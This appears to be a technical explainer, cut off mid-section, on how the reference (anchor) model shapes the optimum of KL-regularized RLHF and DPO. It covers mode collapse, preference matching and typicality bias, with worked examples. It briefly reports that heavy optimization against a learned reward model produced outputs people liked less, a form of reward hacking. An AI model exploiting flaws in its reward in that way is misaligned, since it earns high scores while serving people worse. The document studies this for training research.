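# Choosing and reshaping the anchor distribution in KL-regularized preference fine-tuning

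## What is the anchor, and what does the KL penalty do with it?

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage of language model training. Developers reward the model for replies that people prefer and penalize it for drifting away from a fixed reference model, called the anchor. In theory, the best outcome is the anchor with some probability shifted from low-reward replies to high-reward ones.

### The pipeline and its terms

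A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, and therefore to every possible reply y to a prompt x. Developers usually train it in three stages. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces the base model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the base model to imitate example replies, which produces the SFT model. Preference training comes last and uses comparisons in which a person sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. The prompt, the chosen reply and the rejected reply together form a preference pair. The model being trained is called the policy, the reinforcement learning (RL) term for any rule that chooses actions. The policy is written π, and the anchor is written π_ref.

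A reward r(x, y) is a number that scores a reply. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952, links these scores to people's choices:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Two replies with equal rewards each win half the time, and a reply whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of the time. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to the reward of every reply to a prompt doesn't change these win rates. In the classical method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate network, the reward model, to the recorded choices and then train the policy by RL to earn high scores from it. Those scores are estimates from noisy judgments. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports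 that its labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

Drift from the anchor needs a measure too, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log(P(y)/Q(y))

KL(P‖Q) is the average, over replies drawn from P, of the log of how much more probable each reply is under P than under Q. It is zero when the two distributions agree everywhere and positive otherwise, and its value depends on their order. The reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref), averages over the policy's replies and is large when the policy often gives replies that are very rare under the anchor. The forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over the anchor's replies and is large when the policy rarely gives replies that are common under the anchor. Preference training normally penalizes the reverse KL. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, part of a course on post-training, gives the usual way to estimate it: sample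 replies from the policy, compute the log-probability of the same tokens under both models, and subtract the anchor's value from the policy's.

### Which model early systems anchored on

The anchor is not usually the raw pretrained model, although this was roughly the case in some early experiments. Many descriptions of the method give the impression that it is. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes a penalty for divergence from a pretrained language model, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) restates that paper's result "with the pre-trained model as the prior".

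In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) already modified the pretrained model before using it as the anchor. Their model was a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. For most of their summarization runs, they sharpened it by dividing its logits (the raw scores that the network turns into probabilities) by a temperature of 0.5 for news articles and 0.7 for Reddit posts, which made likely tokens even more likely. Their other tasks asked the model to continue a passage of fiction in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. For these, they first fine-tuned GPT-2 on a collection of books, again set a temperature of 0.7, and anchored on the result.

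Later systems added a full supervised stage between pretraining and RL. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes a penalty on drift from a model already fine-tuned on Reddit summaries. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, then penalized drift from that SFT model at every token. They also tried GPT-3 itself as the anchor and reported similar results, but they give the comparison only one sentence, in a discussion of lost accuracy on public benchmarks, so it is weak evidence about anchors in general. To recover the lost accuracy, they added a term to the objective that rewards the policy for assigning high probability to pretraining text. Increasing the KL penalty instead lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored scores on two reading-comprehension benchmarks.

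The SFT model has been the default anchor since then, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the standard choice. However, some developers run RL directly on a base model with no SFT stage, and Lambert notes that many recent recipes for reasoning models and software agents have dropped the KL penalty.

### Why penalize drift at all?

Korbak and colleagues point out that when a policy is trained only to maximize reward, the optimum puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring reply, or on the replies that tie for highest. They call this distribution collapse. Better exploration would not prevent it, nor would a perfect reward, because nothing in the objective favors a spread of replies. They concede that one might want only the best output in a task such as translation, but argue that a full distribution still carries useful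 information about the model's uncertainty, and that the single most probable output is often a poor one.

The reward model's errors are another reason to keep the policy near the anchor. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, light optimization against the reward model improved the summaries, but with further optimization labelers liked them less, and eventually the reward model's scores were anticorrelated with human preferences. A policy that stays near the anchor keeps producing text similar to the reward model's training data.

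Ziegler and colleagues also used the KL penalty to control content. In their style tasks, people judged only the style, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, so the anchor defined part of the task. In the same project, for example, a bug flipped the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced gibberish. But the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so training still pulled the policy towards natural language. The model learned to write fluent text of the kind that labelers had been told to rate lowest.

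### The objective and its exact optimum

For a given prompt, training tries to maximize

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

where the expectation runs over replies from the policy, and β sets the price of drift. A small β lets the reward dominate. Finding the optimum takes a few lines. Dropping x from the notation and writing both terms as one sum gives

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

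= −β Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β))]

The product π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) is not yet a probability distribution, because it does not sum to 1. Dividing it by its sum Z makes it one:

π_tilt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Substituting this back leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π_tilt)

The term β log Z does not depend on the policy. The KL term is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π_tilt. The tilted distribution is therefore the unique optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) makes this point with the same identity. For any other policy, the objective is below its maximum by exactly β times the policy's reverse KL from π_tilt.

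For example, suppose a prompt has only four possible replies. A, B and C are good and have a reward of 1, while D is bad and has a reward of 0. If β is 0.5, exp(r/β) is e² ≈ 7.39 for each good reply and 1 for the bad one.

| Reply | Reward | Anchor probability | Anchor × exp(r/β) | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.60 | 4.43 | 0.657 |
| B | 1 | 0.25 | 1.85 | 0.274 |
| C | 1 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.055 |
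| D | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.015 |
| Sum | | 1.00 | 6.75 (= Z) | 1.00 (rounded) |

The bad reply falls from 10% to about 1.5%, and the probability it loses goes to the good replies. On the objective J, the anchor itself scores 0.900 and the tilted distribution scores 0.955. A policy that always answers A gets the full reward of 1, but its KL from the anchor is 0.51, which lowers its score to 0.745. Always answering C gets the same reward but scores −0.498, because C is so rare under the anchor. Without the penalty, these two policies would tie for the best score with every other way of dividing the probability among A, B and C. The KL term breaks the tie in favor of the division that keeps the anchor's proportions.

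A smaller β tilts the distribution further from the anchor. The bad reply, D, has a probability of 0.083 at β = 5 and about five in a million at β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, D's probability also approaches zero, and those of the good replies approach 0.667, 0.278 and 0.056. These keep the 12:5:1 ratio they had under the anchor, so if the anchor is concentrated on a few replies, the tuned model can be too. A reply with zero probability under the anchor stays at zero, and a very rare one gains little. If another good reply had a probability of one in a million, the tilt at β = 0.5 would raise it to only about 1.1 in a million. The anchor's coverage, meaning how far it gives non-negligible probability to the replies worth learning, therefore matters as well as how it ranks them.

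Real training only approaches this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues measured the gap using a 124-million-parameter model and an artificial reward that they could compute exactly. They drew many continuations from the anchor and reweighted them by the exponential of the reward over β to estimate the tilted distribution's average reward. After two million training episodes, the length of their main runs, the policy's average reward was clearly lower than this estimate at the same KL. Longer training closed most of the gap. They could compare the two only at moderate KL, because reweighting takes too much computation when the policy is far from the anchor.

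Some developers use no explicit penalty and instead stop training early, which also limits drift from the anchor. *Conditioning Predictive Models* treats this as implicit KL regularization but doubts that the exact result carries over. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) acknowledges the same difficulty but still defends the formula as a reasonable model, because training starts at the anchor and rarely runs to convergence, so the policy usually ends up nearby. This argument seems to justify using the formula to predict the direction of change, but it is weaker support for any exact probability.

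### The anchor as a prior

Korbak and colleagues interpret the tilted distribution as an application of Bayes' rule, which updates a probability on new evidence. The anchor is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the tilted distribution is the posterior. Their appendix derives this by assuming that rewards are never above zero and treating exp(r(y)) as the probability that reply y is acceptable. If a reply drawn from the anchor turns out to be acceptable, the probability that it was y is π_ref(y) exp(r(y)) divided by the overall probability of an acceptable reply. This is the tilted distribution for β = 1, and other values of β only rescale the reward.

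The running example fits the Bayesian interpretation if we subtract 1 from every reward, which doesn't change the differences between rewards. With β = 0.5, each good reply then has a likelihood of 1, and D has a likelihood of e^(−2), about 0.135. Updating lowers D's probability from its prior of 0.10 to 0.015, as in the table.

RL with a KL penalty then becomes a form of variational inference, which searches the distributions a model can represent for the one closest to a posterior. Korbak and colleagues value this view mainly because it separates specifying the wrong target from approximating the right one badly. Choosing a poor anchor is an error in the target, so a better optimizer would only bring the model closer to the wrong distribution.

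The Bayesian interpretation has limits, some of which its proponents acknowledge. It does not explain why reward grew roughly with the square root of the KL from the starting model in Anthropic's RLHF experiments. It also offers little help in choosing settings such as β, and it does not justify using the SFT model as a prior. A prior is supposed to represent what one believes before seeing the evidence, but developers mostly anchor on the SFT model because it is the model they are about to train.

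### Where the anchor enters DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same target without a separate reward model and without RL. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the tilted distribution and solved it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π_tilt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible reply, and nobody can compute it for a real language model. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both replies in a pair answer the same prompt, so the Z terms cancel. Putting the trainable policy π in the place of π_tilt, and asking it to make the recorded choices as likely as possible, gives the DPO loss for a chosen reply y_w and a rejected reply y_l:

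Loss = −log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Training minimizes the average of this loss over the preference pairs. For each reply, the loss divides the policy's probability by the anchor's. The quantity β log(π/π_ref) acts as an implicit reward, so a reply scores well in DPO when it has become more probable than it was under the anchor, whatever its absolute probability. When the policy starts as a copy of the anchor, every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. Each update raises the probability of the chosen reply and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the implicit reward still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

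In the running example, people who behave as the Bradley–Terry model predicts would choose A over D about 73% of the time, and C over D equally often. DPO fits these preferences by multiplying the anchor's odds of each good reply against D by e², or about 7.39, a factor set by the preference data. The odds of A against D rise from 6 to about 44, and the odds of C against D rise from 0.5 to about 3.7.

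At β = 5 the multiplier is only 1.22, so the odds of C against D end at 0.61. The trained policy still gives the bad reply more often than the good one, even though its implicit reward ranks them correctly. This also happens in real models. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO and tested it on held-out pairs. At β = 0.1 the implicit reward ranked 71.8% of the pairs correctly, but the policy gave the better reply a higher probability in only 49.5%. At β = 0.01 the figures were 75.1% and 60.5%.

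Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, DPO's implicit reward can represent any set of Bradley–Terry preferences, whichever anchor the developer picks. The choice of anchor still determines which policy results from fitting those preferences.

### Three jobs, often one model

In preference training, the "reference model" often has three roles. It provides the policy's starting weights, generates the replies that people compare, and serves as the model that the KL penalty keeps the policy close to. The third role makes it an anchor in the strict sense.

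| System | Starting weights | Source of the compared replies | Target of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, style tasks | GPT-2 after fine-tuning on books | The same model, plus the current policy in some runs | The same model |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | SFT model | SFT model, current policy, human-written summaries and baselines | SFT model |
| InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) | SFT model | Mostly SFT models, some RL-trained policies | SFT model |
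| DPO in its standard form (Rafailov and colleagues) | SFT model | SFT model | SFT model |
| Liu, Liu and Cohan, main setting | SFT model | UltraFeedback, a public dataset with scores from GPT-4 | The same SFT model |

Only the penalty target appears in the formula for the tilted distribution. The starting weights affect which replies the policy tries early in RL and how far training gets before it stops. The source of the compared replies affects the reward, because a reward model is most reliable on text similar to its training data. Ziegler and colleagues varied this source while keeping the penalty target fixed. In some runs they kept collecting labels on new replies from the policy as it changed, which helped with summarization but made little difference to the style tasks.

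The original DPO method assumes that the compared replies come from the anchor. Developers who reuse a public dataset often have no access to the model that produced its replies. Rafailov and colleagues recommend that they first fine-tune a model on the dataset's preferred replies and use it as the anchor. This brings the anchor closer to the source of the data, but has the drawback that the anchor has already been trained on the preferred replies.

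Different models can also be chosen deliberately to supply the starting weights and to serve as the anchor. In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the starting weights and preference pairs the same but used a more capable model as the anchor. This isolates the effect of the penalty target, whereas starting a whole run from a different checkpoint changes both the starting weights and the anchor, and either could cause a difference in the final model.

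## Does the fine-tuned policy inherit the anchor's concentration?

A distribution shows mode concentration when it puts most of its probability on a few replies even though many others are just as good. At the exact optimum of the KL-regularized objective, the policy inherits this concentration from the anchor whenever the good replies have equal rewards. When their rewards differ, those differences can cancel the inherited concentration or replace it with a sharper one. Biased preference data and the training process can also narrow the policy.

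### Comparing two replies at the optimum

The sum Z in the tilted distribution is the same for every reply to a prompt, so it cancels in the ratio of two replies' probabilities. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this to compare any two replies exactly:

log[π_tilt(y₁)/π_tilt(y₂)] = log[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

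The log-ratio at the optimum is the log-ratio under the anchor plus the reward gap divided by β.

**Equal rewards.** If the two rewards are equal, the last term is zero, so the ratio is the same as under the anchor for any β. In the running example, the good reply A (0.60 under the anchor) remains 12 times as likely as the good reply C (0.05), even at β = 0.001. Lowering β pushes the probability of the bad reply, D, toward zero but doesn't make C more likely relative to A. Equal rewards are normal in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a checker marks each answer right or wrong and every right answer earns the same reward.

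GX-Chen and colleagues confirmed the result in a simulation with 100 possible outputs. The policy started as a uniform distribution rather than a copy of the anchor. After training, one correct output was about 15 times as likely as another, the same ratio as under the anchor. So a policy can inherit the anchor's concentration through the KL penalty even when it starts with none.

A policy can keep the anchor's ratios without collapsing, however. In the running example, entropy (a measure of how spread out a distribution is) falls from 1.03 nats under the anchor to 0.85 at β = 0.5. It falls only because D nearly disappears, and the spread among the good replies is unchanged. A diverse anchor would therefore give a diverse policy. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always produce a narrow anchor either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised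 fine-tuning can leave a model less or more diverse than its target, depending on the model and the dataset.

If the anchor gives two replies the same probability, the ratio of their probabilities under the optimal policy is exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β). A reward gap of 0.1 at β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, gives a ratio of e^100, or about 2.7 × 10^43. The same gap at β = 0.1 gives a ratio of only 2.7. So with a weak KL penalty, the optimal policy is concentrated even if the anchor is not, and a tiny difference in reward determines which reply it favors.

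**Different rewards and different anchor probabilities.** Here the anchor may favor one reply and the reward the other. Setting the log-ratio to zero gives the one value of β that makes them equally likely:

β = (r(y₂) − r(y₁)) / (log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂))

In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, reply y₁ has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the anchor, while y₂ has a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. The anchor therefore makes y₁ about 6.7 times as likely as y₂. Under the optimal policy, the two are equally likely when β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. At β = 0.15, y₁ is still about 1.3 times as likely as y₂. At β = 0.10, y₂ is about 1.8 times as likely as y₁, and at β = 0.01 it is about 10 billion times as likely. The two probabilities are within a factor of three of each other only when β is between about 0.08 and 0.31. GX-Chen and colleagues use the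 condition for equal likelihood to design a corrected reward, MARA, under which all good replies become equally likely.

Learned reward models rarely give two replies exactly the same score, so RLHF usually falls under this mixed case. Suppose a reward model scored C just 0.01 higher than A in the running example. At β = 0.001, the anchor's 12-to-1 odds in favor of A over C would become odds of about 1,800 to 1 in favor of C. The policy would be more concentrated than the anchor, but it would no longer favor the same reply.

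*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It argues that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse because, if the anchor gives every reply a nonzero probability, the optimum does too. The premise is correct, but the guarantee has little practical value when β is small. A reply that is 10^43 times less likely than its rival still has a nonzero probability, but it will almost certainly never be sampled.

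### Preference collapse and preference matching

Whether the inherited proportions are a fault depends on what proportions the policy ought to have. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, take human preferences as the standard. If people prefer apples to oranges by 70% to 30%, they want the model to recommend apples 70% of the time. In general, they want each reply to have the probability

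π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′))

They call this preference matching, and require it only for prompts without a single correct answer.

The KL-regularized optimum usually misses this target, even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. At β = 1, the policy's odds of giving one reply rather than another are the anchor's odds multiplied by the odds that people prefer that reply. If 70% of people prefer apples and the anchor is evenly split, the policy recommends apples 70% of the time. If the anchor recommends apples 90% of the time, the policy does so about 95% of the time. If the anchor recommends them only 10% of the time, the policy does so about 21% of the time, so it mostly gives the answer that most people like less.

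Values of β other than 1 also distort people's preferences. If the anchor gives two responses equal probability and β = 0.1, fine-tuning raises the odds of people preferring one response to the tenth power, so a 70 to 30 split becomes about 4,800 to 1.

Xiao and colleagues call it preference collapse when the policy practically ignores one side. They show that this happens whenever one reply has no probability under the anchor. They also say that an anchor split of 99% to 1% causes collapse, but in that case which reply the policy favors depends on β. If 70% of people prefer the reply with the 1% share, the policy gives that reply about 2% of the time at β = 1 and about 98% of the time at β = 0.1.

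To see whether real anchors are this lopsided, Xiao and colleagues sampled two replies per prompt from Llama-2-7B and compared their probabilities. One reply usually had almost all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suggest that length may explain this, because a reply's probability shrinks with every token. If so, the test is a poor measure of diversity. A model that chose each token uniformly from 1,000 options would be extremely diverse, yet any particular 20-token reply would be about 10^30 times as likely as any particular 30-token reply.

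Xiao and colleagues then ask which penalty or bonus would produce preference matching. They replace the KL penalty with an unknown function R(π(y)) of the reply's own probability and maximize E[r(y) + R(π(y))]. At the maximum, the following sum must be the same for every reply:

r + R(π) + π·R′(π) = constant

At the desired target, r equals log π plus a constant. Substituting this gives

R(π) + π·R′(π) = −log π + constant

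The left side is the derivative of π·R(π), so integrating both sides and dividing by π yields

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

The two constants do not affect which policy is best. The remaining term is the bonus −log π, whose average is the policy's entropy. Maximizing reward plus entropy is equivalent to using the ordinary KL penalty with β = 1 and a uniform anchor, so the method removes the anchor's bias by discarding the probabilities the anchor assigns to replies.

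In the running example, preference matching gives A, B and C 29.7% probability each, so the 12-to-1 ratio disappears. But it gives the bad reply, D, 10.9%, slightly more than the anchor did, because raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model would sometimes choose it. The target reproduces disagreement among raters, which is useful for questions of taste but less useful when raters are making mistakes.

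A uniform anchor also gives gibberish the same probability as meaningful text. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, and nearly all sequences of them are meaningless. When Xiao and colleagues trained it with the entropy bonus alone, its perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is, token by token) was about 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. The gap was smaller for Llama-2-7B, at 7.15 against 5.48, but some of its output was a single word repeated.

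Their practical version reintroduces the anchor as a filter, applying the entropy bonus where the anchor's probability is above a threshold and the ordinary KL penalty elsewhere. They measured the match as a KL divergence between the policy's split between two replies and the reward model's split. At β = 1 this fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and in the OPT experiments from 1.16 to 0.68. But in the same Llama run the average reply grew from 108 tokens to 254, and the reported entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, so the policy did not become more varied by that measure.

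### When raters prefer typical text

Preference matching assumes that the recorded preferences are worth matching. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the preferences themselves favor familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They cite research in psychology which found that people like things more after repeated exposure and judge easily processed statements to be more truthful. To model the bias, they split the reward into a part for true quality and a part for how likely the reply is under the base model, which they also use as the anchor:

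r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x)

The number α is the strength of the bias, and ε(x) is noise that is the same for every reply to a prompt and therefore cancels. Putting this reward into the tilted distribution gives

π_tilt ∝ π_ref · exp((r_true + α log π_ref)/β) = π_ref^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true/β)

A biased reward has the same optimum as an unbiased reward with the anchor raised to the power γ = 1 + α/β, where α is the strength of the bias and β is the KL weight. Among replies of equal true quality, the bias shifts probability further toward those to which the anchor already gives higher probability. A smaller β strengthens this effect, but if the replies received equal rewards, β would not affect the ratio of their probabilities. Methods that flatten the anchor, such as Soft Preference Learning, lower the exponent.

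More data would not remove the bias, because a reward model that perfectly fits the raters' judgments reproduces their taste. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* makes the same point.

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate replies for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and tested whether the reply with the higher average log-probability per token was also rated more helpful. The fitted α was 0.57 when Llama 3.1 405B Base supplied the log-probabilities and 0.65 when GLM 4.5 Base did, each with a standard error of about 0.07. Moving from one standard deviation below the mean difference in log-probability to one above it raised the predicted chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points. With all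 28,283 pairs and an adjustment for correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

In a broader check with five base models and four preference datasets, the base model gave the preferred reply a higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. This is consistent with a moderate bias, but AI systems supplied some or all of the judgments in two of the datasets.

Neither test fully separates familiarity from quality. Equally correct replies can differ in clarity or completeness, and a predictable reply may also be easier to read. Some of the estimated α could therefore reflect quality rather than familiarity.

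Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, but the formula for γ uses the log-probability of the whole reply, so their values of 0.57 and 0.65 must be rescaled before they are used in it. If all replies are 100 tokens long, the average is the total divided by 100, and an α of 0.57 becomes 0.0057. At β = 0.1, the exponent is then 1.057, and the ratio of A to C in the running example rises from 12 to 1 to about 14 to 1. Without rescaling, an α of 0.57 would give an exponent of 6.7 and a ratio of about 17 million to 1, and an α of 0.65 would give an exponent of 7.5. With the rescaled α of 0.0057, an exponent of 6.7 would require β = 0.001. The direction of the effect follows from the model, but its size depends heavily on reply length and β, and the fitted values do not show that typicality bias causes severe collapse at ordinary DPO settings.

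Another mismatch in applying the formula is that developers usually anchor on an SFT model, while Zhang and colleagues measured typicality with base models. If raters favor text that is likely under the base model, the optimum is proportional to the SFT model multiplied by a power of the base model, which is not simply a sharpened SFT model. It is narrower than the anchor only to the extent that the two models favor the same replies.

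### Do model judges share this taste?

Many preference datasets use language models as judges, so a preference for predictable text in those judges would also affect the reward. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested whether post-training strengthens this preference. They used the checkpoint from every training stage of two open families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, both to write short stories and to judge them. Each judge chose the better story in each of 200 pairs written by the other family. They then estimated how the choice depended on a story's average surprise (negative log-probability) per token, holding length fixed.

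Training made the writers more predictable but barely changed the judges. No trained judge favored the more predictable story by even one percentage point more than its base model did. Because there were only ten writing prompts, the true increase could be as large as 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 points on the pairs that differed most.

The OLMo-2 base model was slightly more likely to choose predictable stories. Its probability of choosing a story rose by about 0.057 for each nat per token by which the story was less surprising. For human raters, an α of 0.57 corresponds to about 0.14 per nat when two replies are nearly tied, so the base model's preference was roughly two-fifths as strong. The estimates for the Zephyr judges all leaned towards less predictable stories, but their uncertainty ranges included zero.

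These results are compatible with the HelpSteer estimate, since they concern different judges and a different kind of text. But they weaken the assumption that a model trained on human preferences will pass on a strong typicality bias when it judges other models' replies. The experiment covered only short fiction and small models, so it does not show how larger judges behave on ordinary chat replies.

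### Collapse through the learning process

All the results so far describe an optimum, but real training may not reach it. GX-Chen and colleagues trained the language model Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded both answers equally. At the optimum, the two answers would keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the anchor. But across a range of β values, all but one of the runs with the ordinary reward ended up giving only one answer. Most settled on 1, which was more likely under the base model. The runs that settled on 2 are especially hard to explain as inheritance, because 1 would still be more likely at the optimum.

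Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a cause in the learning process. They consider a policy that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes and learns by following the exact gradient of its expected reward. Let pᵢ be the probability of outcome i, and let its advantage aᵢ be its reward minus the policy's current average reward. The gradient for the logit of outcome i is pᵢ·aᵢ, and the log-ratio of two probabilities is the difference between their logits, so

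d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢ·aᵢ − pⱼ·aⱼ

The paper's abstract describes this change as linear in the reward difference, but in the theorem each advantage is multiplied by the outcome's current probability. This produces the feedback, because outcomes that are already common in the policy's samples get larger updates, become more common, and then get even larger updates.

Suppose the policy in the running example starts at the anchor and trains without a KL penalty. Its average reward is 0.9, so A and C both have an advantage of 0.1. But A's update is 0.60 × 0.1 = 0.06, while C's is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. In a numerical solution, A is about 34 times as likely as C by the time D has fallen to 1%. Under the tilted distribution, A would still be 12 times as likely as C.

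The feedback is weaker than some of the paper's language suggests. Sinha and colleagues describe a point of no return after which nothing can restore balance. But an outcome's advantage shrinks as it dominates the average, and a better outcome's advantage stays positive as long as that outcome has some probability. If every available outcome has the same reward, all advantages are zero and so is the exact gradient. In the running example, the ratio of A to C changes only while D still has some probability, and it changes more slowly as D disappears.

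Their experiments show severe narrowing in practice. In one, a policy moves through a grid to one of two endpoints with equal rewards, where 35 paths lead to A and 7 to B. They trained it with GRPO, an RL algorithm that scores each sample against the average of its group, and added an entropy bonus. The policy found both endpoints early but ended up going to A almost every time. If it had spread its probability evenly over all the successful paths, as an entropy bonus on whole paths would favor, A would have been only five times as common as B.

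Sinha and colleagues proposed dividing each outcome's reward by how often that outcome appears in the group. They tested this on HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems with several valid answers, using a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model with a KL penalty towards the pretrained model.

| HypoSpace task | Valid answers found with GRPO | With rewards divided by frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Causal inference | 16.0% | 43.9% |
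| 3D reconstruction | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean expressions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

The correction clearly helps the policy cover more answers. It is less clear how much of the original narrowing came from the feedback loop, because dividing the reward by frequency also changes which distribution is optimal.

### Which account applies to a given run?

The theorem by Sinha and colleagues covers only expected reward. They write that it holds regardless of KL regularization as long as the objective remains expected return, but adding a KL penalty changes the objective. Each reply's effective reward becomes r − β log(π/π_ref), which falls as the policy's probability for that reply rises relative to the anchor's. This counteracts the feedback loop, and the two effects balance at the tilted distribution. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty opposes collapse.

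This opposition is stronger when β is larger. If the ratio of A to C has drifted from 12:1 to 34:1, the penalty lowers A's effective reward relative to C's by about 0.5 when β is 0.5, but only by about 0.001 when β is 0.001. In a short run with a weak penalty, the feedback loop may therefore matter more than the optimum. With no penalty, every way of dividing the probability among the right answers is optimal, so the learning process determines how diverse the answers are.

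Standard DPO averages its loss over a fixed set of preference pairs, so a reply doesn't get more updates when the policy starts to produce it more often. The expected-return account therefore does not apply directly to standard DPO, but the log-ratio identity does, because DPO's target is the tilted distribution.

The explanations also make different predictions about what would change the ratio of two good replies, so an experiment could help tell them apart.

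| Explanation | Where it applies | What changes the ratio of two good replies |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited proportions (GX-Chen and colleagues) | Near the optimum, with a KL penalty and equal rewards | A different anchor, but not a different β |
| Reward gaps (GX-Chen and colleagues; Xiao and colleagues) | Near the optimum, with a KL penalty and unequal rewards | A smaller β, which favors the higher reward |
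| Typicality bias (Zhang and colleagues) | Rewards learned from raters who favor familiar text | A smaller β, which favors the reply more likely under the base model |
| Feedback during learning (Sinha and colleagues) | RL on the policy's own samples, with a weak penalty or none | More training, which favors the reply that is already ahead |

Several of these can operate in the same run. RLHF with a learned reward and a small β could involve all of them except exactly equal rewards. Typicality bias should be absent from RLVR when the checker scores only correctness, because the reward then doesn't depend on how familiar the wording is.

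The formulas for the optimum also rest on assumptions that real runs violate. Xiao and colleagues state two of these assumptions, that the policy can represent any distribution over replies and that training finds the best one. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so a change made for one prompt affects others. Training also uses a limited number of samples, and a good reply that never appears among them can't be rewarded. The formulas therefore show which distribution is optimal, but not how close a particular run will get to it or which replies will be lost during training.

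A narrow anchor can also make training fail. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes an experiment outside language modeling, with an anchor fitted to expert behavior. The experiment held the anchor's average behavior at 60% of the best possible performance and varied only how widely its actions spread around that average. As the spread approached zero, the KL terms and the gradients grew enormously, training became unstable, and the policy's rewards stagnated or collapsed.

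## At which stage do measured models lose diversity?

At the exact optimum, preference training keeps the anchor's proportions among equally good replies. A narrow policy could therefore come from a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model that was already narrow, or from preference training that narrowed it further. In most public models that researchers have measured stage by stage, both stages reduce diversity. SFT often removes more, but the relative loss depends on the training data, the model's size and the diversity measure.

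### What the diversity measures capture

Most studies sample several replies to the same prompt and compare them.

| Measure | How researchers compute it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Average the entropy of the next-token distribution over the positions in a reply | Many wordings of one idea give a high value |
| Distinct n-grams | Divide the number of different n-token sequences by the total number | It reflects wording rather than meaning, and falls as replies get longer |
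| Embedding distance | Turn each reply into a vector that represents its meaning, then average the cosine distance between pairs | Replies to one prompt share a topic, so even different answers can be close together |
| Semantic clusters | Group replies that mean the same thing and count the groups | The count depends on the similarity threshold and on reply length |
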